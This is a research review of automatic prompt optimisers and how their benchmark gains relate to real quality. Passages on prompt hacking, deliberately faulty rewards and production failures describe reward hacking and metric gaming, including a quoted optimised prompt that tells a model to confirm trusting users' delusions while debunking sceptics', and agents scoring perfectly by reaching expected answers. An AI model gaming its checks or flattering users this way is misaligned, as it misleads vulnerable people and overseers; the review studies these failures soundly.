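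Muse Spark gave an illegal move in 9% of its replies, even though the prompt listed every legal one. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting may cause some illegal moves, and that better formatting instructions could raise some models' scores without improving their chess. Their study cost about $800, partly because a program can check chess moves without a model judge.

### Small budgets

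Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA thousands of rollouts, which may be too many for a company that pays for every call. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited six optimisers, including their own BudgetAPO, to 250 calls to the task model. They ran each optimiser 105 times, three times for each combination of five task models and seven benchmarks. The starting prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant."

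| Optimiser | Average test score | Runs that returned a new prompt | New prompts more than 1 point worse than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | – | – |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 15 of 105 | 7% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 105 of 105 | 27% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 80 of 105 | 15% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 91 of 105 | 13% |

GEPA returned the starting prompt in 90 of its 105 runs (86%). If those runs gained nothing on average, the 15 new prompts gained nearly 7 points on average, so GEPA was probably limited by its call budget and not by the quality of its rewrites. Its first pass over the validation set alone can take several hundred calls. A smaller validation set would leave more calls for new prompts, as it did in Hu and Tang's experiments.

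BudgetAPO chooses the number of examples according to how noisy the scores are. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples and calculates the standard deviation σ of their scores. It then uses

```
s = (σ / 0.10)²
```

examples for every comparison, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This keeps the standard error of an average score at about 10 points or less. For SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ averaged 0.48 and s was about 23. Since BudgetAPO tests two new prompts per round, 250 calls then allow four rounds. At the minimum of 10 examples, they allow eleven.

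BudgetAPO had the highest average score with all five task models, and its lead over each of the other optimisers was statistically significant. But its developers designed the test for the conditions BudgetAPO was built for, and it beat OPRO by only 2 points on average. The best of the older optimisers varied by task model.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, save calls by postponing full validation. Their version of GEPA adds a new prompt to the pool if it beats its parent on a few training examples, and that prompt can then become a parent. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the method runs only 20 of them on the full validation set and returns the best. With Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five benchmarks, it improved on the starting prompt by up to 11.2 points.

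The researchers chose the 20 prompts either at random or with a small neural network that predicts scores, and neither method was consistently better. One or the other version had the top score in seven of ten comparisons, using 20 full validations where GEPA used 30. Testing two versions raised the chance that one of them would come first, but the result still suggests that GEPA runs more full validations than it needs to.

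### Programs with several agents

More modules make a search harder because one score has to guide changes to many prompts. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tested this on programs made of several *agents*, which are model calls that each have their own role and prompt. Their extension of GEPA optimises each agent's prompt in turn. They compared five arrangements on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools:

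| Arrangement | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Agents answer separately, then vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Agents work in a chain | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| A coordinator assigns work to the others | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| All agents exchange messages | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

Individual results varied far more than these averages. The largest gain in the study was 24 points, for a chain of agents on a tool-use task, and the largest loss was 16 points, for voting agents on maths. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that the study used only 30 of the problems. A loss of 3.3 points would then mean one fewer problem solved.

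Optimisation helped larger teams less. On HotpotQA and a coding benchmark, the average change was +2.4 points with two agents, +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. In the worst case, the score of a coordinator with a team of ten fell from 17% to 5% on HotpotQA.

Bai and Shi also conclude that optimisation helps more when agents exchange structured messages. GEPA's average gain was 4.3 points with fixed fields and 1.6 with free text. But the starting score was lower with fixed fields (17.9 against 21.1), and the final scores were almost the same (22.1 against 22.8), so GEPA may only have recovered points lost to the message format. Their extension of MIPRO supports the conclusion better, since its final score was higher with fixed fields (24.1 against 21.3).

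### What predicts a gain

Giummarra and colleagues define *headroom* as the best score that any prompt could achieve with a given model and task, minus the starting score. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows the best prompt. A low starting score does not guarantee headroom, as the chess results show, and a high one does not rule out a gain. DeepSeek started at 0.852 on maths and 0.815 on HotpotQA, and GEPA improved only the maths score. A better sign of low headroom is that careful hand-written prompts don't help either, as on HotpotQA. In a pilot that started from a prompt the researchers had already tuned by hand, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved it.

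BudgetAPO's proposer normally sees up to three failed examples, each with the requirements it missed. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with counts of each type of failure, the average score across nine combinations of model and task fell by 8.8 points. This is more direct evidence that detailed feedback helps than GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, because those optimisers differ in many other ways.

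An optimiser needs enough calls to write and test several new prompts, and enough examples per test to tell them apart. With 250 calls, GEPA often could not test several new prompts. MIPROv2 always returned a new prompt, but more than a quarter of those prompts scored over a point lower than the original, so it probably chose some of them by luck.

The most reliable gains from optimisation probably come from output conventions that the model doesn't yet follow. The maths benchmark had strict rules about boxed answers, exact values and multiple-choice notation, and the one-line prompt explained little of this. Such rules are easy to state in a prompt and easy to check with a metric, but a developer who knows them can write them down without running a search.

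### Comparing models on unoptimised prompts

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. The result can mislead a company that will optimise the prompt for whichever model it chooses. Suppose model X scores 78% with the shared prompt and 80% with a prompt optimised for it, while model Y goes from 72% to 86%. The shared prompt favours X, but the company would do better with Y. With S(M, P) for the score of model M with prompt P, the two comparisons are

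```
shared prompt:      choose the M with the highest S(M, P₀)
optimised prompts:  choose the M with the highest S(M, P_M)
```

where P₀ is the shared prompt and P_M is the best prompt found for model M.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, measured how often this changes the ranking. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withhold, on three public benchmarks and five datasets from the software company SAP. TextGrad optimised the instructions, with GPT-4o as the proposer. The researchers compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau:

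```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs
```

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five models form ten pairs, so if seven pairs keep their order and three reverse, tau is 0.4. The average tau over the eight datasets was 0.23, so only about six pairs in ten kept their order. On the GSM8K maths problems, Model B was best with the shared prompt, but Model D, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, was best after optimisation.

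The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers ran each optimisation only once. When models score almost the same, chance differences between runs can reverse their order even if the prompts are equally good. Rankings changed little when optimisation had little effect. On a task of sorting requests to a digital assistant, which the models already did well, tau was 0.95. Some models got worse on some tasks, so a company that optimises before comparing should keep the shared prompt as an option for each model.

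### Moving a prompt to another model

A company that changes models has to decide whether to keep its optimised prompt. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and then gave the same prompts to three other models. One benchmark asked for algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof, and the other was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores fit a test of 36 problems per benchmark, so the table gives the number solved out of 36:

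| Task model | Benchmark | First prompt in the search | Optimised prompt | Detailed hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Algebra | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPQA | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Algebra | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | Algebra | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Algebra | 18 | 18 | 19 |
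| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the optimised prompts rely on behaviour specific to DeepSeek and do not transfer reliably. Their results support this only weakly. On each benchmark, the optimised prompt solved one more problem than the hand-written one with DeepSeek and one fewer with Claude. It scored higher than the first prompt in the search in four of the six tests on other models and equalled it in the other two. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini's scores.

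Optimised prompts seem to transfer less well between tasks than between models. When Liu and colleagues tried BudgetAPO's prompts on tasks they weren't written for, the average gain of 7.1 points became a loss of 0.3. The exception was a pair of instruction-following benchmarks, where each one's prompts helped on the other. This fits the idea that optimised prompts mostly describe what a particular task requires, much of which stays the same when the model changes. A company that switches models could reasonably check the old prompt on the test set, then use it as the starting point for a new search.

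### What a benchmark gain leaves open

These experiments used test examples that the optimiser had not seen, but scored the results with the same metric it had optimised. Using new examples reduces the chance that a high test score is due to luck, but the score could still reflect faults in the metric.

GEPA's maths prompt for DeepSeek instructs the model to output only the boxed answer, which removes the written explanation that used to accompany it. Exact match does not score explanations, so the score improves. The new prompt is better for software that needs only the result, but it could be much worse for a tutoring program, where students need to see the working, and neither 0.852 nor 0.908 would reflect that.

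Conversely, SkillOpt's edit on HotpotQA made answers fuller and lowered their F1 score, but some readers may prefer an answer with its qualifications. Testing this would require examining the answers for qualities that the metric doesn't score, as a preregistered study of unscored requirements has since done.

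## Experiments on requirements the metric omits and flaws it contains

A prompt usually contains *unscored requirements*, which the output should satisfy but the metric does not measure. For example, the support desk may tell the model to keep replies under 120 words, while its metric scores only routing and policy.

### Three optimisers and four requirements

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, measured how often optimised prompts break requirements of this kind. They preregistered the study, which means that they fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. (They recorded the plan in their own code repository, not with an outside registry.)

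GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad rewrote prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer. Each run could call the task model up to 500 times. There were three tasks:

- HotpotQA, in the version that supplies the paragraphs, with 450 test questions. For 150 of these, the researchers removed the paragraphs that contain the evidence.
- SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, with 400 test questions. Half of them have no answer in the passage.
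- IFEval, a set of prompts containing instructions that code can check, with 291 test prompts.

Each of three optimisers ran on three tasks with three random seeds, giving 27 runs that optimised the target metric alone. Another 27 runs used a metric that also penalised broken requirements, for a total of 54.

On the two question tasks, the target metric was exact match with a reference answer. The starting prompt also stated these requirements, and code checked each one without a model judge:

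| Requirement | What the prompt asks for | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One JSON object and nothing else | The whole output is valid JSON with the right keys |
| Citations (HotpotQA only) | Titles of the paragraphs that support the answer | Every cited title occurs in the input, and an answerable question has at least one |
| Abstention | "UNANSWERABLE" if the text lacks the information | Unanswerable questions get that answer |
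| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | The number of words |

JSON is a plain-text data format that other software can read. The citation check is fairly weak, since a model can pass it by citing a paragraph unrelated to the answer.

The researchers ran the old and new prompts on the same test items. A *new violation* is an item on which the old prompt met a requirement and the new one broke it, and a *repair* is the reverse. They then calculated

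```
net regression = (new violations − repairs) / all test items
```

Suppose the old ticket prompt keeps 90 of 100 replies under the word limit. If the new prompt puts 12 of those 90 over the limit but brings 5 of the other 10 under it, the net regression is 7 percentage points.

On HotpotQA, every optimiser raised exact match and made the other requirements look much worse:

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
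|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Net regression, citations | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression, abstention | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Net regression, length | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |

Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, while valid citations fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. Chance differences between runs can't explain the fall in valid citations. When the researchers ran the starting prompt twice, at most 0.7% of items showed a new violation of any requirement.

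The other tasks did not show the same damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, abstention improved by 2 to 6 points, and compliance with the length requirement held steady. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation changed the score by less than a point.

### Why the citations disappeared

Violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason why a prompt that makes a model cite carelessly would also make its answers too long. Han and Kim therefore ran an analysis, which they had not preregistered, to look for a common cause.

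The regressions come largely from how the code reads an answer. To check anything except the format, the code takes the first JSON object in the output. If there isn't one, the answer scores zero on exact match and counts as a violation of every other requirement that applies to it. Under the starting prompt, 0.7% of outputs contained no readable object, compared with 27.5% under GEPA's optimised prompt, 47.0% under MIPROv2's and 13.9% under TextGrad's. These percentages nearly match the net regressions on the length requirement. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from outputs without a readable object.

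The JSON objects were missing because the optimised prompts led the model to restate the question and reason through the paragraphs before answering. The researchers limited outputs on the question tasks to 200 tokens, and many responses reached the limit before the JSON appeared. All 1,629 unreadable outputs were exactly 200 tokens long. Among items where both prompts produced a readable object, net regression was within 3 points of zero on every requirement.

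The same limit applied during optimisation, so the optimisers could have rejected prompts like these. They kept them because a missing answer loses only the points for that question, and the reasoning seems to have gained more points on other questions than were lost to the limit. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately.

Part of the loss also went undetected during optimisation because every question in the training and validation sets was answerable. On the 150 test questions without evidence, the model correctly abstained 89.3% of the time with the starting prompt and 32.7% of the time with GEPA's prompts. That difference is about 85 questions per run, out of roughly 124 missing answers. About two thirds of GEPA's missing answers therefore came from a type of question that makes up one third of the test and that GEPA had never scored.

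### A longer output limit

Han and Kim then ran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else:

| HotpotQA, 1,024 tokens | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable JSON object | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression, citations | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
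| Net regression, length | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Nearly all the damage disappeared, and citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt. MIPROv2, which had the lowest exact match of the three optimisers at 200 tokens, now had the highest, so comparing them at only one limit would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

Outputs from the optimised prompts still broke the instruction to return only JSON. Under the starting prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs broke it, mostly by putting code-block markers around the object, which a parser can remove. Under the optimised prompts, the most common violation was reasoning before the object, which appeared in 38.9% of outputs for GEPA, 62.2% for MIPROv2 and 25.7% for TextGrad. Software that searches the output for a JSON object can handle this if the limit is generous, but software that accepts only JSON will fail on every such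 response. Exact match doesn't detect these failures because the scoring code searches for the object.

The optimisers had kept nearly all the requirements. Han and Kim found a key phrase from the requirement still present in 61 of the 63 cases they checked, but regressions occurred in 27 of those 61. Their check only searched for the phrase, so it could not detect a new instruction elsewhere in the prompt that contradicted the requirement.

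Khattab and colleagues' school maths experiment had a similar result. In both experiments, the developer allowed no place for reasoning that would have raised the score. A "reasoning" field at the start of the JSON object might have satisfied both the metric and the parser, though Han and Kim did not try this.

Their study gives little support to the broad worry that optimisers make outputs worse on requirements the metric omits. However, with three runs per optimiser on each task, the researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more, so they may have missed smaller ones. They also tested only one task model and did not carry out a planned replication on an open-weight model. A model that reasons in a separate channel before it writes its output might not produce the same preambles.

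### Why two simple safeguards failed

Han and Kim also tried two safeguards for the requirements. They decided in advance that a successful safeguard had to prevent at least half of the new violations and lower the target metric by no more than one point. Neither safeguard met this standard on the question tasks.

After each optimisation run, the *selection gate* retested the top three prompts on the validation questions plus 50 unanswerable ones. It rejected any prompt with a net regression above zero on any requirement and returned the best of the rest, or the starting prompt if none passed. On HotpotQA, all 21 optimised candidates failed, so the gate returned the starting prompt every time and lost the whole gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match fell from 72–78% to 50–61%.

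The output limit explains most of the HotpotQA rejections, but the rule was also too strict given the noise. In three HotpotQA runs, the starting prompt failed when the gate compared it with its own earlier results, because one or two items had changed by chance. Each additional requirement gives a harmless prompt another way to fail. If random changes make such a prompt look worse on a given requirement 30% of the time, it passes four independent checks only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A rule that allowed for the measured noise would reject fewer good prompts.

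**Changing the metric.** The *in-loop gate* gave an output its normal score only if it met every requirement, and zero otherwise. It also reported the violation to the proposer. These are the results on HotpotQA at 200 tokens:

| Measure | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match without the gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match with the gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Strictly valid JSON without the gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
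| Strictly valid JSON with the gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

GEPA and TextGrad found prompts whose outputs followed the format far more often, but exact match fell by 6 and 14 points. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, and most of the reductions were less than the required 50%. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its gated runs on the question tasks, and Han and Kim did not find out why.

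The gate still lowered accuracy at the longer limit of 1,024 tokens. Exact match for GEPA's prompts was 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it, and for TextGrad's it was 42.8% with the gate and 54.9% without it. The model also wrote its reasoning first less often with the gated prompts, which probably explains at least part of the difference. If so, the format rule conflicted with the accuracy target, and no gate could fully satisfy both.

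The gate also penalised harmless and serious violations equally. An otherwise perfect answer wrapped in code-block markers scored zero, as did a missing answer, so the starting prompt scored about 5% on HotpotQA and 0% on SQuAD 2.0. If a developer's parser removes the markers, the metric should also remove them before scoring, so that the penalty applies only to outputs the software can't use.

### Prompts that tighten the task

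In Han and Kim's study, the side effects came from something the metric did not measure. An optimiser can also satisfy the metric's checks more reliably by changing what the prompt asks for. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this *prompt hacking* and defines it as producing prompts that game the evaluation criteria in undesirable ways.

They give two main kinds of example:

- **Changed numbers.** A task asks for at least 50 sentences, and the optimised prompt demands exactly 65. Another prompt sets a limit of 200 words where the task allows 300.
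- **Extra bans on words.** The optimised prompt forbids words or phrases that the original task never mentioned.

Both can make an automatic check more likely to pass. Language models often miscount, so a target of 65 leaves room for error. The experiment ran each prompt 20 times and preferred one that passed every time, which strongly favoured such margins. Suppose a model asked for at least 50 sentences writes enough of them 95% of the time. It will pass 20 times in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If asking for exactly 65 raises the rate to 99.5%, the probability becomes about 90%.

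Researchers at the company Distyl AI compared TextGrad with their own optimiser, PrefPO. In PrefPO, one model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and explains which is better, and another model rewrites the losing prompt. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal also tells the rewriting model to change as little as possible. The test used 148 difficult tasks from IFEval, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as the proposer. They optimised each task's prompt separately.

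| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Average length, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1.0 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

A model judge, GPT-4.1, decided whether each prompt was a hack by majority vote over three classifications. No people checked the results. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had touched, so it clearly produces false positives. If its false positive rate were the same for every method and it missed no real hacks, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But TextGrad's prompts were much longer, and a longer prompt contains more that the judge could wrongly flag. All three classifications agreed for 83% to 91% of the optimised prompts, which shows that the judge is consistent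 but doesn't establish its accuracy.

The category is also wider than reward hacking. Asking for 65 sentences when the task requires at least 50 makes responses meet the requirement more often, so the higher score is correct. But such restrictions can make a response longer than necessary or rule out a suitable word. Singhal and colleagues argue that they lower quality in ways the target metric doesn't measure and can cause unexpected behaviour in deployment.

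They suggest that PrefPO hacks less because comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes have less chance to build up. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also didn't measure hacking by GEPA or MIPROv2, because they look for one prompt to use on many inputs and each task in the experiment had its own prompt.

### Deliberately faulty rewards

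Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, removed the doubt about what counts as a hack by building the faults into the metric themselves. They did the research in the summer of 2025 and released an updated paper in June 2026. They created three tasks, each with a reward that a model could exploit:

- **Hinted MMLU.** The model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. It earns the reward by following the hint when there is one and by answering correctly when there isn't.
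- **Targeted Sycophancy.** Simulated users describe mistaken or speculative beliefs. A record of past conversations shows whether each user tends to accept advice from AI uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users but not with the sceptical ones.
- **Word Chain.** The model links words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticises its own chain. A model judge reads the criticism along with the chain and may reject links that the model admits are weak, so the model scores higher if it claims that they are all sound.

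The researchers optimised prompts with GEPA and also trained models with reinforcement learning. They then looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's optimised prompt and in the trained models' chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

In all three tasks, a significant majority of GEPA's prompts that produced frequent hacking described the hacking strategy, while models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

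One GEPA prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly instructs the model to search the user's record and sort the user into one of two groups. People who consult doctors or lawyers, or who check facts, are "Skeptics", and the model should debunk their suspicions. People who follow advice without review are "Believers", and the model should confirm their suspicions as true. In the prompt's sample replies to someone who thinks their floor tiles are tracking them, the model tells a Skeptic that there is no scientific evidence for this and tells a Believer that industrial surveillance is a documented reality. By contrast, the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated the two groups differently.

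The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, for example by agreeing with a trusting user. They expect the chain of thought to reveal more on tasks that require planning, such as cheating on a programming test.

Another reason for the result is that GEPA can change the model's behaviour only through the prompt, so whatever it has learned must be in that text in some form. Reinforcement learning stores what it learns in the weights, and the model need not write any of it down.

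### Deleting the exploit

A readable exploit is also easy to remove. Biddulph and Carroll *sanitised* each optimised prompt by having a language model delete the parts that described the hacking. In general, models given the sanitised prompts hacked less, the faulty reward fell and the true reward rose. In the sycophancy example, the sanitised prompt no longer sorts users into groups, but it still advises explaining that there is no scientific evidence, drawing on psychology and neuroscience, and recommending steps such as therapy.

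Deleting the exploit lowers the faulty reward, so GEPA's search would not favour this edit, and another run with the same reward would probably bring the exploit back. A lasting fix has to change the reward or the data, and reading the optimised prompt can help identify what to change. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing accidental hints from the questions in Hinted MMLU and hiding the self-criticism from the judge in Word Chain.

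Biddulph and Carroll also shortened prompts automatically by removing the parts that did not contribute to the reward. This made the sycophancy scheme easier to see, and they present it as an aid to interpretation. Preparing a prompt for use this way would be risky if the metric omits some of the developer's requirements. For example, an instruction to keep replies under 120 words adds nothing to a score that ignores length, so the procedure could delete it.

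The study found several limits to the approach:

On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which may be because some strategies are hard to put into words. The researchers narrowed the gap by showing GEPA example outputs from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning. This helped even when the examples left out that model's chain of thought.

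**Exploits present before optimisation.** If the task model already exploits the metric under the starting prompt, the optimiser doesn't need to add the exploit to the prompt. The absence of an exploit from the optimised prompt therefore doesn't prove that the program isn't using one. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism that the prompt asked for, even before optimisation. The researchers had to strengthen that instruction before they could test whether optimisation would undermine it.

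In a few cases, the sanitising model deleted the main description of the exploit but left text that still encouraged it. One Hinted MMLU prompt described the task model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script. When the hint was a fake grading script, this line made the model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. Hacking continued, though less often than under the full prompt.

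The examples in a prompt can also lead a model to use an exploit that no instruction describes. This matters for BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2, which put past runs into the prompt as demonstrations. A reviewer who finds no bad instruction would still have to read every demonstration and work out what behaviour it encourages.

### What a reviewer can see in a prompt

Wahi notes that because an optimised prompt is plain text, a team can keep each version, compare it with the last and return to an earlier one. Reading the prompt is a good way to find copied examples, instructions to use outside tools and changes to the output format. It would also reveal the sycophancy scheme and, to anyone who has the original task, the change from "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65".

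Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could carefully inspect the single prompt that a run produces and notice odd remnants. But a language model did the sanitising in their experiments, so the evidence doesn't show how well people would do. The length of the prompts will also affect how easy they are to inspect. Singhal and colleagues found that TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters on some tasks, and that about a third of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive. When 16 researchers and engineers rated a sample of prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement).

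The text of a prompt may not show what the model will do with it. In Han and Kim's study, a reviewer could have confirmed that the prompt still contained the instruction to output only JSON, and perhaps noticed new text that encouraged reasoning. The reviewer could not have told from the text that many answers would exceed the 200-token limit, because that limit was set outside the prompt. The final prompt also does not show how the search arrived at it. For this reason, *Reflection in the Dark*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, describes GEPA's search as a black box. The paper reports a run from a defective starting prompt in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

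A reviewer therefore also needs to run the old and new prompts on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Han and Kim's results suggest several details that matter:

- The test should use the same output limit and the same parser as the live system.
- It should include kinds of input that were missing from the optimisation, such as questions without an answer.
- It should count missing answers separately, since one missing answer can register as a violation of every requirement at once.

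After deleting a suspicious instruction, the reviewer should rerun the comparison, because leftover wording may still have an effect. None of this needs a large budget, since all of Han and Kim's runs and evaluations cost $88 in model calls.

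## Reports from systems in use

Companies have published accounts of running prompt optimisers on their own work. These accounts can show that a gain or failure occurred in a working system, but not how common it is, because companies choose which projects to write about. For example, DSPy's list of production users includes only companies that have described their use publicly or agreed to be listed, so a company that tried an optimiser and gave up is unlikely to appear. An account also can't show why a result occurred unless the company changed one thing at a time and compared the outcomes.

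Headline figures are especially hard to interpret. According to DSPy, which links to a talk, Shopify moved a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model, optimised it with GEPA, and got a solution about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable. DSPy's list of users links to the same talk but gives a cost reduction of about 550 times. The two figures may refer to different baselines or different stages of the project, and "twice as reliable" means little without the metric.

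### Loops for contracts, compliance and code

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes failures in working systems, drawing on several months of running optimisation loops on ten sets of 9 to 100 test cases each. Nine sets cover legal and commercial documents, with questions such as whether a contract clause breaks company policy. The tenth covers code quality.

In the main loop, one model diagnoses failed cases, another drafts a small edit to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the edit, reruns the cases and keeps the change if the training pass rate has not fallen. A simpler loop rewrites the instructions of a model judge that rates code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores.

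### A broken prompt with a better score

In an early prototype of the code-rating loop, the metric was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference score. Lower is better. The failure went like this:

1. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder.
2. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained none of the expected rating fields.
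3. The software that reads the ratings found none and filled in a 3 for every quality, without reporting an error.
4. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. The loop selected the broken prompt as the best candidate.

An invented example shows how a useless judge can win on this metric:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D | Mean error |
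|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Working judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Default rating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

The working judge scores the programs one point too high but ranks them correctly. The default rating doesn't distinguish between them, even though its error is half as large.

The default had unintentionally become part of the metric. A safer default would have been the largest possible error, equivalent to the score of 0.0 that DSPy gives a crash.

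### A wrong label that removed correct rules

Another failure came from incorrect labels. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a program converted their feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One contract lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, but the conversion program labelled it compliant. The contract-review agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, and the metric counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to eliminate the false alarm. This improved the agent's agreement with the labels but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

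Wrong answers did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' tests, but here the prompt contained the correct rule, and the wrong label rewarded the optimiser for removing it. Keeping some cases out of the search may not help, because their labels came through the same conversion program.

People also make labelling errors. The delivery company DoorDash checked 35 human ratings of how well a store matched a search query and judged 19 of them wrong. The sample is too small to give an error rate for all its ratings, and DoorDash was not running an optimiser at the time. But an optimiser using such ratings would have rewarded many wrong answers.

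### A higher pass rate from wording alone

In the compliance sets, the agent also had to explain its decisions, and a model judge compared each explanation with the human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

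Some of the rise may have been justified. Wahi also describes a case in which the agent and the human reviewer rejected the same clause for different but valid reasons. The agent objected that the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer objected that the clause belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If there were more cases like this, the original 23.1% was too low.

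The two percentages also seem to cover different numbers of explanations. In a set of 9 to 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. Human grades for the explanations before and after the change would show how much they improved.

Wahi also reports that agents in some early tests got perfect scores because they had access to the expected answers, and that they did not repeat those scores after losing access.

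### From 15 directories to 54

Wahi tuned the code judge on 15 directories of code, and it matched the reference scores exactly for 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the 15 were part of the full set and their results stayed the same, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Overfitting to the small set probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the reference scores also changed. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model scored the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The judge may therefore have disagreed with the model on some directories where it would have agreed with an engineer. Wahi acknowledges that this uses a model's scores as ground truth, which the report argues against.

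Rewriting the judge's instructions did not help much. These are the results on the 54 directories, with the percentages converted to counts:

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
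| Reasons before scores | 28 | 0.57 |

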